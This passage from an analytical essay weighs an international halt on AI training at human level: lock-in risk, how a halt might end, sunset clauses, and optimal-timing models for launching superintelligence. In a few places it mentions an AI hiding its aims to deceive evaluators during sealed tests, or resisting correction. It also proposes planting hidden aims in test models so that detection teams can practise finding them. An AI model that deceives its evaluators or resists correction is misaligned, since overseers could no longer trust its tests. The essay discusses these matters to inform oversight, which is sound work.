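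In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve a regime's aims far more reliably than any human heir. An institution could keep exact copies of the AI systems that enforced its founding rules, compare them regularly and replace any that had changed. It might then pursue the same aims for millions of years. This wouldn't require superintelligence, so halting AI at human level wouldn't remove this danger. A halt might also help an existing regime by preventing anyone else from building stronger AI.

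The main reply is that unrestrained AI would also concentrate power. Scher and colleagues warn that if a company built a superintelligence it could control, between one and ten people might command the most powerful technology in history. A halt would give the public time to create checks on whoever eventually controlled it. Carlsmith accepts this as a possible benefit, but points out that the distribution of power can get worse during a pause, whereas safety research rarely goes backwards. He also worries that a halt could give authoritarian countries time to catch up with democratic ones.

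The reply shows that tyranny is a danger with or without a halt, but not which danger is greater. The one-to-ten scenario also assumes somebody can control superintelligence, which MIRI's researchers doubt.

Whether a halt lowers the risk of lasting tyranny may depend on how long it lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that building superintelligence now carries a 10 per cent risk of lasting tyranny, that careful preparation during a halt would halve this, and that enforcing the halt adds a 0.1 per cent risk each year. A 20-year halt would reduce the total risk to about 7 per cent. After 54 years the total would be back to 10 per cent, and if nobody ended the halt, it would keep rising above the risk of building superintelligence now.

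### How a temporary halt could become permanent

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good." Bostrom worries that a pause could come too early and discredit later ones, or that it could never end. Carlsmith reports that Bostrom also worries a pause may move influence over AI from companies to governments, and perhaps to their armed forces. Many people would welcome that change, but a ministry that gained power through a halt would have a reason to oppose ending it.

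The MIRI agreement would make it easy for a halt to last longer than necessary, because it has no end date and either the United States or China could veto any loosening of the limits. This protects against short-term pressure, as Scher and colleagues argue, but it also means that a country behind in AI could prolong the halt to stop its rival from using a lead, even after the original danger had passed.

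More members would make the halt harder to end, because all of them would have to agree to lift the limits. Suppose the council voted every three years and each member had an even chance of agreeing, independently of the others and of earlier votes. The halt would then last 12 years on average with two members and 96 years with five. Real governments would influence one another and learn from earlier debates, but requiring unanimity would still favour the status quo.

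Even if supporters of a compute halt promised that it would be temporary, it could become permanent through a reasonable decision to renew it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent this way. It took effect in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. They had good reasons, since few people wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons.

Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that they don't want permanent monitoring. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* points out that they propose a treaty of unlimited duration although they seem to want superintelligence eventually. These positions are compatible, because a treaty without an end date can still end. The 1987 treaty banning medium-range nuclear missiles had no end date either, but the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. Such a collapse of trust would be among the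 worst ways to end a compute halt. Whether the treaty gives later governments a workable way to end it deliberately matters more than what Yudkowsky and Soares intend.

### What ending a halt requires

Governments need to say in advance what would count as safe enough to end the halt. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions might include a record of solving alignment problems over several years, wide agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence, strong protection against misuse and a single project that the whole world could monitor. Leaders might also want progress on unemployment and concentrated power. These are sensible aims, but the draft treaty contains no test of whether they have been met, so someone who wanted the halt to continue could always say that unemployment was still too high.

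Better conditions for ending a halt would be tests that researchers could publicly pass or fail. For example, independent teams might choose situations that ten new models had never encountered, and researchers would have to predict how the models would behave. Passing would be better evidence of safety than a general feeling that the field had matured, though it would not prove that superintelligence was safe.

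The conditions for ending a halt also must not demand near certainty. Carlsmith points out that waiting has its own risks, so requiring formal proof could keep a halt in place after it had stopped helping. Suppose safety research cuts the remaining risk from AI by 5 per cent a year, and other dangers that superintelligence would remove carry a 0.1 per cent risk each year. Waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk from AI falls to about 2 per cent. Waiting until it fell to 0.1 per cent would take another 58 years and add a risk of nearly 6 per cent from the other dangers, while reducing the risk from AI by less than 2 percentage points.

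Someone must then judge whether a developer has met the conditions. Carlsmith thinks this could work reasonably well within one country, where a company could give its evidence to a regulator that had no AI project of its own and would keep the company's secrets. An international regulator, though, would employ people from rival countries, and each government would assume that some of them were spies. If the evidence revealed a better way to train AI, it could help the secret projects that the halt was supposed to prevent.

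The MIRI agreement would make this problem worse because its technical body would have to pass everything it learned to both the United States and China. That may be acceptable for small training runs, but a safety case for superintelligence could contain extremely valuable secrets. An American company would have to show the Chinese government how its system worked to get permission to build it.

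Governments could solve the problem by sharing all their methods, but the leading country would lose its advantage. They could also test the finished model in a sealed building and release only the results. Inspectors would bring tests in but could not take storage devices out. A 1991 nuclear treaty is a partial precedent. Under it, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged nearly all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights, which showed whether a missile met the treaty's limits without revealing its whole design.

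Unlike a missile, an AI might deceive its judges by hiding its aims during a sealed test. The judges would then need to know how the developer had trained it and what was happening inside it, which is the information developers most want to keep secret. Better ways to detect such deception would therefore make a halt easier to end, as well as making AI safer.

### A single halt or step-by-step approval

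Carlsmith thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause in which researchers solve the problem and then AI development returns to normal. He prefers a system that checks AI at each new level of ability. A developer would show that the next level was safe enough, get approval, build it, and use it to learn what the following level would require. The standards could also change. For example, if a reckless secret project were about to catch up, it might be right to approve a safer project that would otherwise have had to wait.

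An on-off halt is simpler than step-by-step approval. A ban on training above a certain size is easy to understand, and inspectors don't have to judge anyone's safety research. Under step-by-step approval, governments would also have to share sensitive evidence repeatedly instead of once. Carlsmith admits that a complete stop might be worth having if further progress were dangerous enough and a more flexible system proved too complicated.

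Small steps make mistakes easier to notice but create more chances to make them. If each of ten approvals had a 1 per cent chance of letting through a catastrophic system, the total risk would be 9.6 per cent, the same as one large decision with that chance of error. The steps are worthwhile only if experience with each system makes the next judgement much more reliable. This seems likely when the steps are small, but Scher and colleagues fear that the hardest problems will appear only when a failure would be irreversible. Earlier successes might then encourage false confidence.

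A halt at human level would work best if governments began with a simple ban, since they would need time to build trust and set up inspections, and then raised the limit in small steps as researchers met the stated conditions. The MIRI agreement already has some of the necessary rules. Its technical body could propose a higher training limit or allow a particular larger run under supervision, and either council member could object.

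### Expiry dates and other safeguards

Carlsmith suggests splitting authority between independent bodies, requiring openness, and adding sunset clauses, which end a power on a fixed date unless governments renew it. Each of these safeguards has a precedent, but none removes the danger completely.

| Safeguard | Precedent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | New START, a US–Russian nuclear treaty, had a ten-year term and allowed one five-year extension | Limits may end while people still need them |
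| Separate bodies to set rules and inspect | Separate treaties created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the ban on spreading nuclear weapons | The same powerful countries may dominate both |
| Penalties for leaking secrets | IAEA staff can face criminal charges | A spy may accept the risk |
| Public reports | The IAEA publishes detailed findings despite its duty of secrecy | Governments may withhold the worst news |
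| Protection for whistleblowers | European law protects people who report breaches of its AI rules | It is weakest where the government is the offender |

Sunset clauses are the most direct way to keep a halt from becoming permanent by default, because the halt would end unless governments agreed to renew it. But this could make the halt too fragile. If the United States and China each had a 90 per cent chance of renewing a ten-year agreement, the chance that both renewed would be 81 per cent. A 50-year halt would need four renewals, so it would have only a 43 per cent chance of lasting.

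Governments could reduce this problem by having the limit rise by one small step when it expires, instead of disappearing. A failed vote to renew it would then loosen the halt without setting off a race. Governments could also make powers over individuals expire sooner, since these would be the most useful to a tyrant and do less to prevent superintelligence than the limit on large training runs. Permission to question researchers or search private AI use might end after two years, while the training limit might last for ten years at a time. Similarly, emergency changes to the limits in the MIRI agreement lapse after 30 days unless the council approves them.

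## How to weigh a halt against going on

A halt gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer. Meanwhile, people die of diseases that superintelligence might have cured, and humanity stays exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. Whether a halt is worth these harms, and for how long, depends on how dangerous superintelligence would be today, how fast that danger falls, and whether the halt ends. It also depends on whether one counts only people now alive or everyone who might ever live.

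### Launching now or never

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, which counts only people now alive, starts with a choice between launching superintelligence at once and never launching it. The average person today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching has a chance x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

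(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true if x is less than 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent. If superintelligence could not stop ageing and only raised people's years from 40 to 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

The limits are higher if superintelligence also makes life better. If a year of life after launch were worth two years of life now, launching would justify a risk of up to 98.6 per cent in the first case and 66.7 per cent in the second.

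Under a halt at human level, people might live more than another 40 years because machines would help develop new treatments. If they could expect another 60, it would not be worth taking any risk to launch a superintelligence that offered no more than that. But if it offered 1,400, the acceptable risk would fall only from 97 to 96 per cent. Better medicine during the halt therefore makes little difference to this rule unless human-level AI can slow ageing itself.

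### How long people now alive should wait

People can also launch later, once researchers have made superintelligence safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk from AI falls by a fixed fraction each year while people go on dying of other causes. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p = (m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + s)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate afterwards, and s is the rate at which the risk from AI falls. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, and m₁ at 1/1,400. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, people should launch once it is down to about 19 per cent. If it starts at 50 per cent, that takes 9.4 years.

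The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. A 3 per cent discount rate means that people value each year of life about 3 per cent less than the year before it.

| Yearly fall in AI risk | Discount | Risk starts at 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | No wait | No wait | 14 years | 36 years |
| 1% | 3% | No wait | 29 years | 76 years | 97 years |
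| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 14 years | 16 years |
| 10% | 3% | 2.6 years | 11 years | 16 years | 18 years |
| 50% | None or 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |

When safety research goes very fast, people soon have little left to gain by waiting. When it goes very slowly, they gain little each year and may die before they benefit. The longest waits come when research is slow and the starting risk is very high. (For a 1 per cent yearly fall and a starting risk of 95 per cent, the version posted on the forum LessWrong gives 14.3 years without a discount, but Bostrom's formula gives about 31.)

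Discounting matters because most of the benefit of superintelligence lies centuries away. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. Superintelligence would then offer less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much. By the same formula, launching now instead of never would be worth a risk of up to 44 per cent, compared with 97 per cent without discounting.

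Discounting the future can lengthen or shorten the best wait before launch, depending on how good life would be afterwards. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year. If life after launch is no better than life now, a 3 per cent discount lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If it is twice as good, the same discount shortens the best wait from 9.2 to 6.7 years, because impatient people also dislike waiting for a better life.

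Bostrom's constant death rate probably makes all these waits too short. A rate of 2.5 per cent would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the actual number. Most people alive today will not die for decades, so fewer people would die during a short delay than his model implies.

Carlsmith uses a death rate of 0.75 per cent. With that figure in Bostrom's formula and a 10 per cent yearly fall in AI risk, people should launch when the risk reaches 6 per cent instead of 19 per cent. If the risk started at 20 per cent, they should wait about 11 years instead of eight months. The best wait would actually be somewhat shorter, because people now alive would be older by then and dying at a higher rate, but it would still be several years.

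### Objections to counting only life expectancy

Critics object most strongly that the model leaves out future generations. Carlsmith calls ignoring them "a morally glaring omission". A reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued on LessWrong that the same reasoning would have led earlier generations to risk extinction for a slim chance of immortality. Suppose a medieval alchemist had offered a potion with a 5 per cent chance of giving everyone 1,400 more years and a 95 per cent chance of killing them all. It would have raised their life expectancy from 40 years to 70, so by Bostrom's first rule they should have drunk it, even though doing so would probably have ended humanity.

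Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the view "all-things-considered". He studies it because it may be part of a more complex ethics, or one party in a "moral parliament", where someone unsure which moral view is right gives each some votes. He added that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now.

Governments plan climate policy decades ahead and nuclear waste storage for hundreds of years, but they have often put the demand for cheap fuel ahead of climate policy. Their behaviour shows that they have some concern for future people, but not how much. It also can't settle how much future people ought to count.

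In the model, a one-in-three chance that everyone dies is also no worse than the certain death of a third of the population. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the model's best time to launch is when the risk is still 32 per cent. Anyone who cares about the future should think the gamble is worse, because the survivors of the certain deaths could rebuild. Yet few people would approve even a technology that was certain to kill a third of humanity so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Even if it is fairer for everyone to run the same risk than for some to die for others' benefit, fairness among people now alive doesn't make up for the loss of everyone who would have come after them.

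Life expectancy is a poor measure even of what people now alive want. Bostrom accepts that few people would toss a coin between dying immediately and doubling the time they have left. He therefore tries a version in which each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, using a curve from studies of health choices. For the choice between launching now and never launching, without discounting, this lowers the acceptable risk only from 97 to about 93 per cent.

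Haggstrom argues in *Full speed ahead!*, a response to Bostrom's paper, that this is still far from what most people would accept. He expects that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept in order to live to 1,000, would wonder whether the questioner was on drugs rather than answer 95 per cent or even 1 per cent. Someone who cared only about their own lifespan and refused even a 1 per cent risk would have to value 1,400 years only about 1 per cent more than 40. Few people can value long life so little, so those who refuse probably also care about their children or humanity, which the calculation leaves out.

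Haggstrom would require a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone built superintelligence, and he criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. On LessWrong, Bostrom replied to a similar objection that a patient makes the final decision about surgery but may still want someone to analyse the risks. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't settle who should decide for everyone.

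*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says that its analysis does not by itself support any policy. Haggstrom thinks this lets Bostrom disown reckless conclusions, and that Bostrom is responsible for putting off considering the interests of future generations. That missing half of the calculation is not hard to sketch.

### The choice for humanity as a whole

A minimal model by Binder (2021), which *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* summarises, applies the same reasoning to civilisation. Before launch, humanity faces a yearly background risk, h, of destruction from causes other than advanced AI. At launch, it faces a single risk from AI, p, which falls at a rate s while people wait. If the launch succeeds, superintelligence removes the background risk. The chance of success after waiting T years is

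e^(−hT) × (1 − p(T))

The first part is the chance of surviving the wait, and the second is the chance that the launch then goes well.

An extra year of waiting reduces the risk from AI by about s × p. It costs about h × (1 − p), the chance that something else destroys humanity when the launch would have succeeded. Waiting pays until the two are equal, which happens when

p = h ÷ (s + h)

Suppose the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls at 10 per cent a year. Carlsmith uses a background risk of 0.1 per cent a year. The table compares this case with a more dangerous world.

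| Yearly background risk | Launch when AI risk reaches | Best wait | Chance of success after waiting | Chance of success if launched now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 96% | 80% |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 84% | 80% |

The best halt for humanity is longer than the best halt for people now alive because individuals die much faster than civilisations. Carlsmith concludes that a delay is worthwhile if the risk from AI falls by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points a year, depending on whether one counts threats to humanity or to individuals. In the illustration, the risk falls by 1.9 points in the first year. The yearly fall stays above 0.75 points, his figure for individual deaths, for about ten years, and above 0.1 points for about thirty.

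He thinks this usually justifies at least a few years of delay, and possibly many more, if governments can start and end the halt rationally. He also criticises supporters of restraint who would halt AI over a risk of 1 per cent or less without asking how fast it is falling. The illustration supports this criticism, because with a background risk of 0.1 per cent, waiting stops being worthwhile once the AI risk falls to 1 per cent.

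By the same formula, the people who decide might launch too early. A leader who is old, or who fears losing a war, may face a personal risk of 5 per cent a year. A leader who cared only about surviving that danger would launch once the risk from AI was below 33 per cent (0.05 ÷ 0.15). At a risk of 20 per cent, that leader would launch immediately, even though humanity would do best to wait 30 years.

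If safety research achieved nothing, s would be zero and the formula would favour launching however high the risk, because a constant background risk would eventually destroy humanity anyway. This result depends on the background risk never falling. If it halved every century from 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have an 82 per cent chance of surviving it, slightly better than the 80 per cent chance of surviving a launch whose risk stayed at 20 per cent.

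### When the halt might never end

So far, the halt always ends on time. Now suppose it ends at the best moment with probability r, and otherwise never ends. Count a flourishing future with superintelligence as 1 and extinction as 0, and let v be the value of a permanent halt. The halt is better than launching now if

r × (chance of success after waiting) + (1 − r) × v > chance of success now

If a permanent halt is worth nothing, r must be above 0.80/0.96, or 83 per cent, in the first row of the last table. In the more dangerous world of the second row, it must be above 95 per cent. The thresholds are this high because launching now already has an 80 per cent chance of success, so a halt can improve on it only a little.

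If people without superintelligence could build a future worth 30 per cent of the best one, the first figure would fall from 83 to 76 per cent. The starting risk makes a much larger difference. In the next table, the background risk stays at 0.1 per cent and safety progress at 10 per cent a year.

| Starting risk from AI | Best wait | Chance of success after waiting | Chance of ending needed if a permanent halt is worth nothing | If it is worth 30% |
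|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16 years | 97% | 98% | 96% |
| 20% | 30 years | 96% | 83% | 76% |
| 50% | 39 years | 95% | 53% | 31% |
| 80% | 44 years | 95% | 21% | Any |

At a starting risk of 80 per cent, launching now is worth only 0.2, so someone who values a permanent halt at 0.3 should prefer a halt even if it were certain never to end. Someone who puts the starting risk at 5 per cent should support a 16-year halt only if they are almost sure it will end. So two people could agree on how likely governments are to lift a halt and still disagree about whether to begin one.

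A halt that ends too early does much less harm than one that never ends. If the 30-year halt collapsed after ten years and developers launched at once, the risk from AI would have fallen to about 7 per cent, and the chance of success would be 92 per cent. These figures assume that the developers used what safety researchers had learned. A sudden race with stockpiled chips could raise the risk back to 20 per cent or more.

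For the same reason, a short halt that is sure to end can be better than a longer one that may never end. A ten-year halt certain to end would also give a 92 per cent chance of success. A 30-year halt would do better only if it had at least a 95 per cent chance of ending.

A longer halt may also be more likely to become permanent, as institutions become established and people get used to it. If a permanent halt is worth nothing, a 1 per cent yearly chance of the halt becoming permanent has the same effect as an extra 1 per cent of background risk. This shortens the best halt from 30 years to 7.

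*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* suggests a psychological reason why people might keep putting off the end of a halt. Someone who has decided to swim may still hesitate at the edge of cold water, because an unpleasant minute now seems much worse than the same minute tomorrow. Ordinary discounting could explain this only with a rate of about 50 per cent a minute. Leaders facing the risk of a launch might likewise postpone it each time the date came round.

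Even perfectly consistent leaders could keep extending a halt. If the people in charge are always healthy and middle-aged, each group may prefer to wait a few decades, then hand over to successors with the same preference. Bostrom thinks competition would usually prevent this, but it might not if one government or international body controlled when the halt ended.

Stalled research could have a similar effect. Suppose officials used Bostrom's timing model with a starting risk of 50 per cent and expected the risk to fall by 10 per cent a year. They would plan to wait 9.4 years. If research went as expected, they would have 8.4 years left after one year. But if the risk had not fallen and they still expected it to start falling soon, they would again plan to wait 9.4 years. This could repeat indefinitely, so at each review officials should check whether the last period of waiting reduced the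 risk as much as they had predicted.

### Testing the assumptions

The model's chance of success depends only on the starting risk and the ratio of background risk to safety progress, so making safety research ten times slower lowers that chance as much as making the background risk ten times higher. The table changes one assumption at a time from a case where the risk from AI starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, the background risk is 0.1 per cent, and a permanent halt is worth nothing.

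| Change | Best wait | Chance of success after waiting | Chance of ending needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 years | 96% | 83% |
| AI risk falls at 50% a year | 9 years | 99% | 81% |
| AI risk falls at 2% a year | 72 years | 89% | 90% |
| AI risk can't fall below 5% | 28 years | 91% | 87% |
| Superintelligence is five years away without a halt | 30 years | 96% | 91% |

The last row corrects a bias towards the halt. Researchers could also use the years before superintelligence arrives if there were no halt. If it is still five years away, the risk would fall from 20 to about 12 per cent by then, so going on would have an 87 per cent chance of success instead of 80. This assumes that researchers would work as well during a race as during a halt. If the race distracted them or made superintelligence arrive sooner, the correction would be smaller.

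Progress may not be steady. In Bostrom's multiphase model, it is fastest just after researchers get access to AGI, which would favour a shorter halt than a constant rate does. If most of the danger appeared only in systems above human level, which researchers could not study during the halt, the risk might also stop falling long before it reached 1 per cent.

The model also assumes that a successful launch ends all other dangers at once. Carlsmith doubts this because the first years after the launch might still be dangerous. Thorstad's argument against a sudden leap in machine intelligence also gives reason for doubt. If he is right, any protection that depends on much greater intelligence would arrive slowly.

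If superintelligence only halved the background risk, people would gain less by launching and should wait longer. Bostrom's formula for individuals applies here if one replaces the death rates with humanity's yearly risks before and after launch. With a background risk of 0.1 per cent before launch and 0.05 per cent afterwards, people should launch when the risk from AI reaches 0.5 per cent, after 37 years instead of 30. If superintelligence left the background risk unchanged, launching would never improve humanity's chance of survival, and its other benefits would be the only reason to launch.

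Existing AI would affect the background risk during the halt. Carlsmith thinks it could make biological attacks easier at a faster rate than defences improve, which he considers a reason to pause earlier if governments are going to pause at all. AI could also help prevent such attacks. A halt at human level could therefore match either row of the earlier table, so the best wait could be 8 years or 30. Stopping at a lower level might keep the background risk down, but researchers would have weaker systems to study and use in their work.

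Finally, the model assumes that nobody builds superintelligence during the halt. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* warns that a pause could drive the work underground, into less cooperative countries or into military projects, where safety research might be less competent.

Suppose that each year of the halt carries a 2 per cent chance that a secret project launches superintelligence, and that such a launch has a 50 per cent risk of catastrophe. The best halt would then last about 8 years instead of 30, and the overall chance of success would fall from 96 to 84 per cent. Better inspections could therefore justify a much longer halt, even if safety research went no faster.

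### Which measurements would help most

The starting risk matters most. As it rises from 5 to 50 per cent, a range that covers many serious disagreements about AI, the required chance that the halt ends falls from 98 to 53 per cent. Researchers can't measure the risk from superintelligence directly before it exists, but they could test human-level systems for the behaviour that would make it dangerous, such as hiding their aims or resisting correction, and see whether this became more or less common as the systems became more capable.

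Governments need a less exact figure for safety progress, because the required chance changes little unless progress is very slow. If the risk fell by 50 per cent a year instead of 10, the required chance would fall only from 83 to 81 per cent. If the risk fell by only 2 per cent a year, the required chance would rise to 90 per cent. To find out whether progress is that slow, one team could plant hidden aims in test models every year and another could look for them. If the second team missed 40 per cent of the aims one year and 36 per cent the next, the share it missed would have fallen by a tenth. This would be a fair measure only if the planted aims were as hard to find as real ones.

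Background risk also needs only a rough estimate. If it were 0.01 per cent a year instead of 0.1, the required chance would fall from 83 to 81 per cent, but if it were 1 per cent a year, the required chance would rise to 95 per cent. Governments should therefore watch for signs that the risk is rising towards 1 per cent. They could track how much human-level AI helps untrained people with dangerous laboratory work, and how quickly health agencies detect an unfamiliar germ.

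The required chance depends heavily on how much a permanent halt is worth. If a permanent halt were worth 60 per cent as much as the best future, instead of nothing, the required chance would fall from 83 to 55 per cent. Measurement alone can't settle that value, because people can learn which futures would still be possible without superintelligence, but they also have to decide how much those futures matter.

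The chance that a halt would end is the hardest figure to estimate, because nobody has ever ended one. Governments could gain some evidence by agreeing to a one-year halt and seeing whether they lifted it on time. In the example, a one-year halt that ended as planned would raise the chance of success from 80 to 82 per cent, so the trial would be worth running even without the evidence.
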